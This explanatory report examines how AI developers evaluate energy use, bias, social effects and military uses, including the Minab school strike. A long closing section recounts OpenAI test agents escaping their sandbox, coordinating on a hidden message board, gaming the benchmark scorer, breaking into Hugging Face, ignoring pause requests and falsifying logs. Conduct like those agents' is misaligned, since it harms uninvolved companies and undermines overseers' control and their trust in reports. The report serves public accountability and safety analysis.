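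Google's definition of water use has been criticised because it leaves out the water that power plants use. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that researchers put the true figure far higher. If power plants consumed two litres per kilowatt-hour, for example, a median prompt would need about 0.5 ml more, nearly tripling the total. That would still be a tiny amount for one person, but a town deciding whether to approve a data centre needs to know the centre's total consumption, which a per-prompt figure does not show.

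Multiplying Google's median by the number of prompts would not give that total. Suppose that 90 of every 100 prompts used 0.24 watt-hours each and the other 10 were long tasks that used 10 watt-hours each. The median would be 0.24 watt-hours, but the average would be about 1.2, roughly five times as much. Google chose the median so that unusual prompts would not distort its estimate for a typical one, but those prompts still use electricity. The gap between the median and the average may matter more as people give models longer tasks. Most earlier estimates covered only ordinary chat, but Willison links to work by Simon P. Couch on the electricity use of coding agents.

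Efficiency figures also don't measure total energy use. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, but Google's total use would still have risen if people had sent 50 times as many prompts.

Other developers have published less. As of March 2026, Anthropic had given no energy figure per query and had reported no emissions in any public filing, according to the environmental website Earth911. Outsiders can run a downloadable model on their own machines and measure the electricity it uses to answer questions. But Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* concludes that independent researchers can't really determine how much energy training uses.

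Google's paper would probably get a 3 on Reuel and colleagues' scale because it explains its method and exclusions carefully, even though it omits training and most of the water use that critics care about. It also came out after Google had released the models. Reuel and colleagues note that figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared about 6 to 18 months after release, too late for customers who had already chosen a model.

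### What current bias tests measure

Anthropic's September system card has three tests under "bias and integrity", and Anthropic listed the same three in a system card in June.

- The first is the test of political even-handedness, with its paired requests from opposite sides. Anthropic calls even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias" in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).
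- The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes. A question might describe a man and a woman at a meeting, say nothing about their jobs, and ask which of them is the secretary. The right answer is that the text doesn't say.
- The third test covers election integrity, which has more to do with misuse and accuracy than with the unfair treatment of social groups.

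In its July system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists one bias test, the First-Person Fairness Evaluation. It gives a model the same requests from users with typically male and typically female names and checks whether the replies differ in harmful ways. This is closer to ordinary chatbot use than multiple-choice questions are, but it compares users only by the gender their names suggest.

Unequal performance is a separate problem, because a model can avoid every stereotype and still give some people worse answers. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly in English and 80% in Yoruba, and 98% of the questions are in English, its overall score is 94.7%. The weakness in Yoruba barely lowers the average. Anthropic's card reports two multilingual benchmarks as measures of capability, so a reader who looks only at the section on bias would miss them. The card has no section on energy, emissions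 or privacy.

None of these tests measures what happens to someone who applies for a job. A more direct test would give a model the same CVs under different names and ask it to choose candidates. If it shortlisted 30% of applicants from one group and 27% from another, the three-point gap would mean 15,000 fewer interviews for every 500,000 applicants from the second group. Like the British institute's experiment on career advice, such a test would measure a decision that affects people's lives.

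### Who should test for bias

Developers have a reasonable argument for leaving some of this work to others. Whether a difference in treatment is unfair depends on the setting. A model that mentions pregnancy more often to women may be giving good medical advice, but doing the same in a job interview could be illegal. A company building a recruitment tool knows which applicants the tool will assess and which laws apply, while the developer of the underlying model often doesn't. One university interviewee described bias as "very contextual", and a startup employee called most social-impact categories "fairly nebulous and hard to measure".

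Reuel and colleagues leave finished products out of their study because they accept that bias depends on context. But they argue that biases in a model carry over into the products that other companies build with it. Testing the model early can't show how much harm a product will do, but those companies can use the results to decide where to look for it.

The researchers have the better argument. The danger of a model's biological knowledge also depends on context, such as who is asking and whether they have a laboratory, but developers test for it anyway and explain what the results leave out. Having a thousand employers look separately for the same fault is also wasteful when the developer could find and fix it once. And the largest developers sell finished products of their own. OpenAI, for example, deploys ChatGPT itself, so it can't leave the testing to another company.

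Developers could sensibly test common uses, such as screening CVs, marking essays and giving medical advice, and publish the results. Employers and hospitals would then test their own systems with their own data. This division would not need a universal definition of fairness, since each test could report the differences between groups and the people responsible could decide which are acceptable.

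### Jobs, inequality and the concentration of power

The seven subjects leave out some of AI's most important social effects. The framework behind the study separates properties of a model, such as stereotyped answers, from effects on people and society, such as changes in employment, inequality and who holds authority. Reuel and colleagues cover only the properties of models because the effects on people and society depend on how the models are used.

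This was a sensible choice for a study of release reports. A developer can quickly test a model for stereotypes, but no test before release could show how many translators will lose their jobs. Capability tests can show that a model translates well, which suggests that jobs may be at risk. But cheaper translation could also increase demand, and employers might keep their translators and give them more work.

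To measure AI's effect on jobs, researchers need employment records from before and after companies adopt it, along with a comparison group. Suppose employment falls by 8% in occupations where AI can do much of the work and by 3% in similar occupations where it can't. The difference of 5 percentage points estimates AI's effect only if employment in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. If high interest rates had hurt software companies more than hospitals, they would account for some of the difference. Researchers can get stronger evidence when a company introduces an AI tool in some offices months before others, particularly if it chooses the offices at random.

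Even a perfect study of this kind would rarely show how many lost jobs to report in the system card for a particular model, such as Claude or GPT, because employers use several models and replace them often. Developers could still help by sharing data on which tasks people hand over to their models.

To measure inequality, researchers need to know who gains as well as who loses. If AI made a firm's staff 20% more productive, the benefit might go to the staff, the firm's owners or its customers. Researchers could link wage records to company accounts to help separate these possibilities. Average income can rise while most people get poorer, so it would not show who benefited.

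Concentration of power is even harder to measure, because there isn't a single thing to count. A company might have a modest share of chatbot users but a very large share of the computing power its competitors need. Researchers would have to look at several kinds of evidence, such as market shares, ownership of data centres, and how easily a hospital or government department could change suppliers. Financial cost, one of the study's seven subjects, is relevant because expensive training keeps smaller organisations out. But 54% of release reports gave no information about it, and developers disclosed less about cost for closed models than for open ones.

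## Military use of general-purpose models

An intelligence officer may use an AI system to choose targets, and the system may work as its makers intended. If a resulting strike kills children in a school, the harm fits neither misuse nor loss of control, the main categories in developers' safety frameworks. The officer was authorised to use the system and did not set out to harm civilians, so the harm isn't misuse, and it isn't loss of control because people could still direct the system and switch it off.

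The law leaves a similar gap. California's definition of catastrophic risk exempts lawful federal activity, and Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Because the EU exclusion applies only to exclusive use, a developer that sells a general-purpose model to civilians must still assess that model's systemic risks, even if an army uses it too. But the Act does not require anyone to show how often a military targeting system built on the model misidentifies a school as a barracks.

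### What safety means to defence engineers

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers' safety tests are the wrong basis for approving military systems. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation. Their argument has three parts:

1. In defence engineering, safety means showing that a specific system, in a specific use, keeps risk below a level that society has agreed to tolerate.
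2. Tests of a general-purpose model's abilities, or of whether it follows human intentions, cannot show this.
3. Calling such tests "safety" work helps armed forces to adopt systems that would fail the older standard.

The idea of a tolerated level of risk comes largely from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers would estimate the risk, and society would decide through its representatives how much to accept.

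A simple calculation shows why the specific use matters. Suppose that software proposes targets, some of the proposals are wrong, and a human review catches most of the errors:

expected wrong strikes = proposed targets × error rate × chance that the review misses an error

With 10,000 proposals and an error rate of 1%, the software would propose 100 wrong targets. The number of wrong strikes would then depend on how many of these errors human reviewers catch. Engineers normally use safety integrity levels to grade protective equipment, such as emergency shutdown systems, by how often it fails when needed, but the same arithmetic applies to human review.

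| Chance that the review misses an error | Safety integrity level | Expected wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Bottom of level 1, the least demanding | 10 |
| 1% | Boundary of levels 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 0.1% | Boundary of levels 2 and 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | Boundary of levels 3 and 4 | 0.01 |

Suppose software proposes 10,000 targets and is right about 99% of them. If a review catches nine in ten of the errors, the army would still make ten wrong strikes. Using the software to strike ten times as many targets would, at the same error rates, lead to a hundred wrong strikes.

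Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does its job acceptably where people will use it. About 300 trials without an error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 would give the same confidence that it is below 0.1%. These figures hold only if the trials resemble wartime conditions, so armed forces add field testing, from war games and simulation to exercises with live forces.

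Khlaaf and Myers West describe the engineering tradition correctly. The Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, calls for eliminating hazards where possible and reducing the rest, and it defines thresholds for acceptable risk. It is less helpful for targeting because there is no agreed error rate to test against. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and require armies to take feasible precautions, but they don't set a permitted percentage of mistaken strikes. Starr's method also depends on the people at risk having some say in the limit, and civilians in an enemy country have none. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge part of this difficulty, writing that governments would have to settle whose safety counts.

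### Accurate detection and wrong targets

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a model's score on puzzles or general knowledge doesn't show how it would perform in target acquisition. Aviation regulators, for comparison, approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying "vehicles in general".

A 2019 strike in Syria illustrates the difference. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that an early version of the Pentagon's Maven software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two of the three men inside and cost the third an arm. According to the survivor, they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.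 If his account is right, the strike hit civilians, but the software's output would still be scored as correct in a test of vehicle detection.

Khlaaf and Myers West cite a report that an Israeli algorithm estimated how many civilians were near a target by counting mobile phones. This missed people whose phones were switched off and children who had none, so a full primary school could look almost empty. In benchmark design terms, the phone count had poor construct validity because it did not reliably measure how many civilians were present.

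Developers can fairly reply that their capability tests serve another purpose. A biology test measures whether a stranger could get dangerous help from a model, and nobody offers it as proof that the model can read satellite images. Misuse testers worry that a model can do more than the test revealed, while an army should worry that it will perform worse in the field. A commander can therefore conclude little from a high score, but a low one is useful. If a model often mistranslates Arabic, a commander doesn't need a field trial to know that it shouldn't interpret intercepted calls in Gaza. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Israeli forces used such models for this purpose despite evidence of poor accuracy in Arabic.

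They go too far in rejecting average human performance as a yardstick on the grounds that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. People already identify targets and make terrible mistakes, so a commander needs to know whether the software makes things better or worse. The comparison has to include the number of strikes, because software that halved the error rate but led to ten times as many strikes would cause five times as many mistaken strikes.

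### Whether the word "safety" lowers the bar

Khlaaf and Myers West call the change in vocabulary "safety revisionism". Engineers traditionally write a safety case for one application in one environment, to show that the system meets an existing target. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google's framework uses "safety case" for something that sets the target itself. An official who manages military risk might see the term and assume that the developer had written a safety case in the traditional sense.

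Khlaaf and Myers West's main institutional example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. They say the task force evaluated capabilities instead of applying existing safety practice. The Pentagon then created a Rapid Capabilities Cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation" and published little about its testing methods.

This shows that the Pentagon wanted to move quickly, but not that developers' vocabulary was the reason. Fear of falling behind China would explain the hurry just as well, and Khlaaf and Myers West themselves give that fear a large role. Better evidence of the vocabulary's influence would be a procurement decision in which an official accepted a frontier safety evaluation in place of a military one.

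Armed forces also have testing rules that don't depend on what AI companies mean by "safe". Besides MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon has Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It is less clear how far the directive covers planning software that only suggests targets to a person. These rules also help only if commanders follow them under time pressure.

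### The strike on Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The first day's strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets in parallel, so this average doesn't measure how long each review took.

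Maven combines data from sources such as drones, satellites and radar. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to US officials, Maven helped to identify high-priority targets and choose the weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how military staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

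The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the places hit on the first day. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

The school was fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

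Most of the reported causes concern old information and people who didn't check it:

- **A missed note:** an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share information properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.
- **Ignored warnings:** senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two people told CNN that they did so for "expediency", as reported by Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*.
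- **Human error:** officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake.
- **Over-reliance on AI:** O'Connor lists this among the causes given in media reports that cite US officials.

The last two are compatible. An outdated record is a human failure, but fast software could make it more dangerous by leaving people less time to question it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target. That is a plausible general concern, but it is not evidence of what happened at Minab, and no public finding establishes that AI caused the strike.

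The reported causes also show a weakness in the earlier calculation, which assumed that review catches every kind of error equally well. Semafor points out that reviewers with the same outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A review that catches 90% of random errors may catch none that come from the database it relies on, and adding reviewers would not help unless one of them looked at a recent satellite image. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) regards the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

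### What the companies know

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Outsiders can't answer that question while the Pentagon withholds its findings.

Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven at the time. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since a point of interest may become a target after an officer reviews it. The difference still matters for any evaluation, because many false alarms are acceptable in a tool that highlights places to review but not in one that drafts a strike list.

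In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had in the Minab strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports his view that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. His view addresses the contract, but not whether that person had the time and information to make a good decision. If even the chief executive doesn't know how the military used the model, Anthropic can hardly learn from the outcome the way OpenAI could when users complained about flattery.

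Claude may not have been the only general-purpose model involved in the war. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration, while defending one of Elon Musk's data centres in court, acknowledged using Grok to enable strikes on Iran.

OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) classifies the Minab strike as an AI incident, while noting that Claude's exact use is uncertain. The AI-generated explanation for the classification is that an AI system was involved in an operation that harmed civilians. By that standard, a program that scheduled fuel deliveries for the aircraft might also qualify. Researchers who use incident databases to count harms should therefore not assume that AI caused the harm in every entry.

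### Limits in a contract

Developers have mostly dealt with military use through rules for customers, and some have loosened those rules. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024. Google dropped a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons in February 2025.

Anthropic also relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept two bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms. The company refused on 26 February, two days before the war began.

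On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with different results:

- In August, a federal judge in California found that a parallel designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports.
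- In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a separate procurement law. The majority wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform authorised functions, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.
- In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

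The majority's fear reveals another conflict over what counts as safe. If Claude refused to help with an autonomous attack, Anthropic would say that a safeguard had worked, but a commander depending on Claude would say that the system had failed when he needed it. Defence engineers require systems to be available, so they would want to know in advance exactly when a model will refuse.

Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions covered what reportedly happened in Iran, where people approved the strikes. A contract determines which uses are allowed, but it doesn't show how well the system performs in them. Two systems could both comply with a rule requiring a human decision, even if one gave the reviewer an hour and a recent photograph and the other gave ten seconds and a map from 2013.

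When Anthropic explained its refusal, it said that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the Pentagon had not accepted its offer to work together on reliability. The claim about reliability is believable, but testing it would require defining the weapon, the setting, the error rate to measure and the level of error to tolerate. Anthropic's capability thresholds include none of these because they concern catastrophic risks.

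The dispute also complicates Khlaaf and Myers West's argument that AI companies use safety language to speed up military adoption, because Anthropic, which has an elaborate safety framework, gave up contracts over a limit on military use. But Anthropic was also deciding for itself how much risk was acceptable, which Khlaaf and Myers West think technologists shouldn't do. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department made a similar complaint for the government, writing that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Khlaaf and Myers West, however, want legislatures, courts and the public to set the limit.

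### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can try to measure AI's effect on targeting from records of who died. Shabibi examined Somalia, where the Pentagon introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased and that there was no evidence the software had reduced it. This is one of the few kinds of evidence about outcomes rather than abilities. But the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so the analysis can't separate the software's effect from other changes in the campaign. It also concerns software that recognises objects in drone footage, which is very different from a language model such as Claude.

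The Pentagon has much better information and has not always used it. After a strike, the military assesses the damage in three stages. It finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said this stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but nobody had ordered it by early July. A US official replied that an independent investigation had taken its place. That investigation reached the military command in April, and the Pentagon hadn't released the findings by late November.

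One of Cohen's sources gave a less flattering explanation, that senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025. That year, a third-stage assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the head of the agency that wrote it later lost his job. If so, the harm at Minab went partly unmeasured because measuring it might have been embarrassing, and better test methods would not solve that problem.

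Congress has some power to force disclosure. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. But a report on one strike would not give an error rate. To calculate one, the Pentagon would have to count mistaken strikes with and without AI assistance, and record how often reviewers reject the software's suggestions and how old the underlying intelligence was. It could probably publish yearly totals without helping an enemy. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He added that military AI tools lack features that prevent civilian harm because armed forces rarely ask for them.

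## The Hugging Face break-in: harm during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days after shutting the agents out, so OpenAI could not keep the incident private the way the Pentagon could keep its findings on the Minab strike private. Safety frameworks rely on such tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, but they pay much less attention to what the model might do during the test.

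### The test and the intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI uses such results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had reduced its models' tendency to refuse and left off the filters that protect its public products in order to measure the most the models could do. Britain's institute switches safeguards off for the same reason.

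The attack involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without general internet access. The table follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the alert of 27 June, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

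| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the message board, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload a shared internal service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to erase the message board, and restarts its cyber tests |
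| 8 July | Agents working on ExploitGym set up a new board |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face logins and break into the company's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices agents attacking its own research computers, connects them to Hugging Face and discloses its role |

The OpenAI staff who handled the July outage and decided to restart the tests did not know about the message board that their colleagues had seen in May.

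Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also used accounts on four other services. This harm was fairly small compared with what they could have done with the credentials they had collected for Hugging Face's databases and cloud systems.

### What the investigators found

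OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises studying about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. It attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the research model.

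Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They found a shortcut to the flags within hours, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check *how* they got each flag. They then spent most of their effort making a cheat look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test never made that check, so the shortcut would have passed and the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

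OpenAI gave a different motive in July, when it wrote that the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions. The difference matters because hiding the solutions more carefully would have done little to stop agents that were mostly trying to understand the marking. However, METR's conclusion depends on the agents' written reasoning, which was so extensive that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI models they describe as often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

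OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, could redact non-public information, and agreed on seven questions, which left out how effective its safeguards were and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

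### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

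The warnings in May and June give the state a good argument. OpenAI could have stopped the test because its agents had already reached the internet without permission, even though the warnings didn't show that agents would attack another company.

The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered the problem. The state writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August report credits the company's own monitoring, which raised an alert on 19 July. KQED reported that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by itself days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

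According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that agents escaped OpenAI's control more than 80 times in tests, a figure it attributes to the company's answers to investigators. OpenAI had told the public about only 27. If that is right, the company's public disclosures covered at most a third of the escapes.

California is relying on its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Its AI law, SB 53, would have been a poor fit because nobody is known to have been injured and the damage was far below that law's threshold for a catastrophe. The unfair-competition law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $132,500 per defendant, about a third of the cost of the computing used in METR's investigation. A court might count violations differently, but the orders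 the state wants, which would force OpenAI to change its practices, probably matter more than the penalties.

### Rules for models inside the company

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained some rules for internal use. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

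OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". For that level, the April 2025 version of the framework called for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment, but it is unclear whether a benchmark run counts as deployment. The research model that did most of the damage was not going to be released to the public, so a pre-release review would not have covered it.

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

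OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made in August:

- Monitoring is now compulsory for all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- For its Astra models, monitoring covers every use with tools.
- After a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the work.
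- Models that run code need stronger isolation from the internet and from other internal systems.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Astra had just shown signs of reaching the Critical threshold, so OpenAI would have needed tighter controls anyway. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training again. More escapes could mean that the controls were still too weak or that monitoring had become better at catching them.

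### Tests of one agent and behaviour in groups

Benchmarks usually run each agent separately and report an average. Suppose one run in 10,000 finds a way onto the internet. A tester who tries 100 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs. At the same rate, the chance that at least one agent gets out in 20,000 runs is about 86%, and if the agents can communicate, the others may soon know how.

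Communication also changed what the agents did. METR found that one agent coordinated much of the early work and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing a task to collect information for the rest. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, although no person had approved anything.

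A test of one agent can also understate what many agents could do together. METR concluded that the group achieved several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. But the investigators found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped, and OpenAI describes agents blocking one another's work and ignoring requests to pause.

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began during training where agents were supposed to work together. The habit seems to have carried over to tasks they should have done alone, and it became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI could have measured the habit before July by counting how often supposedly separate agents left messages for one another, which a score for hacking ability would not reveal.

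The transcripts can't establish that the group corrupted its members, although METR's 90% figure may suggest it. The ExploitGym agents mostly found the message board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so many of them might have attacked something without encouragement. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same model the same impossible tasks without the board. METR couldn't run this test because OpenAI had locked the research model away after the incident.

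Laboratory experiments with other models could show whether agents copy one another's cheating, but they would not establish why these agents attacked Hugging Face. Copying a shortcut on an invented office task is also very different from breaking into a company. The incident is still a strong reason to test agents in groups, including agents that are supposed to be separate.

### When the score becomes the target

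An ExploitGym score is meant to measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. A model that honestly solved 500 other tasks would score 56%. If it then used the shortcut on those 198, its score would rise to 78%, and a reader would think it had become much better at hacking. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people, or in this case agents, aim at it.

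The score could also have greatly understated the agents' hacking ability. Breaking into a real company is better evidence of that ability than any task in the benchmark, but it added nothing to the score. A reader who saw only the score would not have known about the break-in, which was the most important result of the test.

Scoring the method as well as the answer makes cheating harder, but it may also give a persistent agent more reason to study and deceive the scorer. The agents went to Hugging Face because they expected this kind of scoring. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 unsolved ones, which suggests a simpler remedy. Testers can remove broken tasks and credit agents for reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI says it is now training models to report impossible tasks.

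Even then, a score would have to come with a record of how the agent achieved it. That record may also be unreliable, because some agents also tried to falsify the logs of their actions. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small trials.

### Testers' time, access and money

Outside evaluators are in a poor position to do this kind of checking. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in the week after OpenAI's disclosure, reports that some had only days to examine a model before release, down from weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model and soon hit its usage limits.

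Costs were rising as well. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder cyber benchmark based on serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive said that buying one such flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark with 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said many of the difficulties arose because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

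Two agreements in the autumn improved conditions for a few outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced an agreement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

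People who work inside a company can watch training and internal tests instead of waiting until a few days before a launch, so these agreements do much to solve the problem of time. METR spent eleven weeks on its study of research at Anthropic, compared with six days on the break-in. Access is better for the chosen organisations, but Anthropic's other evaluators get less, and the companies still decide whom to invite. Working inside a company doesn't change the price of unpublished flaws. Both arrangements are voluntary, so the dependence that Lawrence Chan described remains.

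### A useful warning or a hazard in itself

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". On this view, it is better to learn that agents can cooperate, escape and attack a real company while they are working on a benchmark than after criminals have similar models. The test alerted the public, other developers and security teams to a danger that had been mostly theoretical, and it led OpenAI to change how it monitors its research. These real benefits would be a good argument for the test if the damage had stayed inside OpenAI. But the warning came from an attack on a company that had never agreed to take part, and no benchmark score would have revealed that attack.

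Others see the test itself as the danger. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird criticised OpenAI for managing a security test so badly that it ended in an attack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable, misaligned model will do harm during training or internal tests, so release is no longer the most important barrier.

Other incidents support Hobbhahn. According to Gioino, Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring Anthropic uses on its public products. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the British institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. OpenAI says the institute deliberately allowed internet access in one set of its tests to imitate a real attacker's conditions.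 Tests run by public bodies and independent evaluators can therefore cause this kind of harm too.

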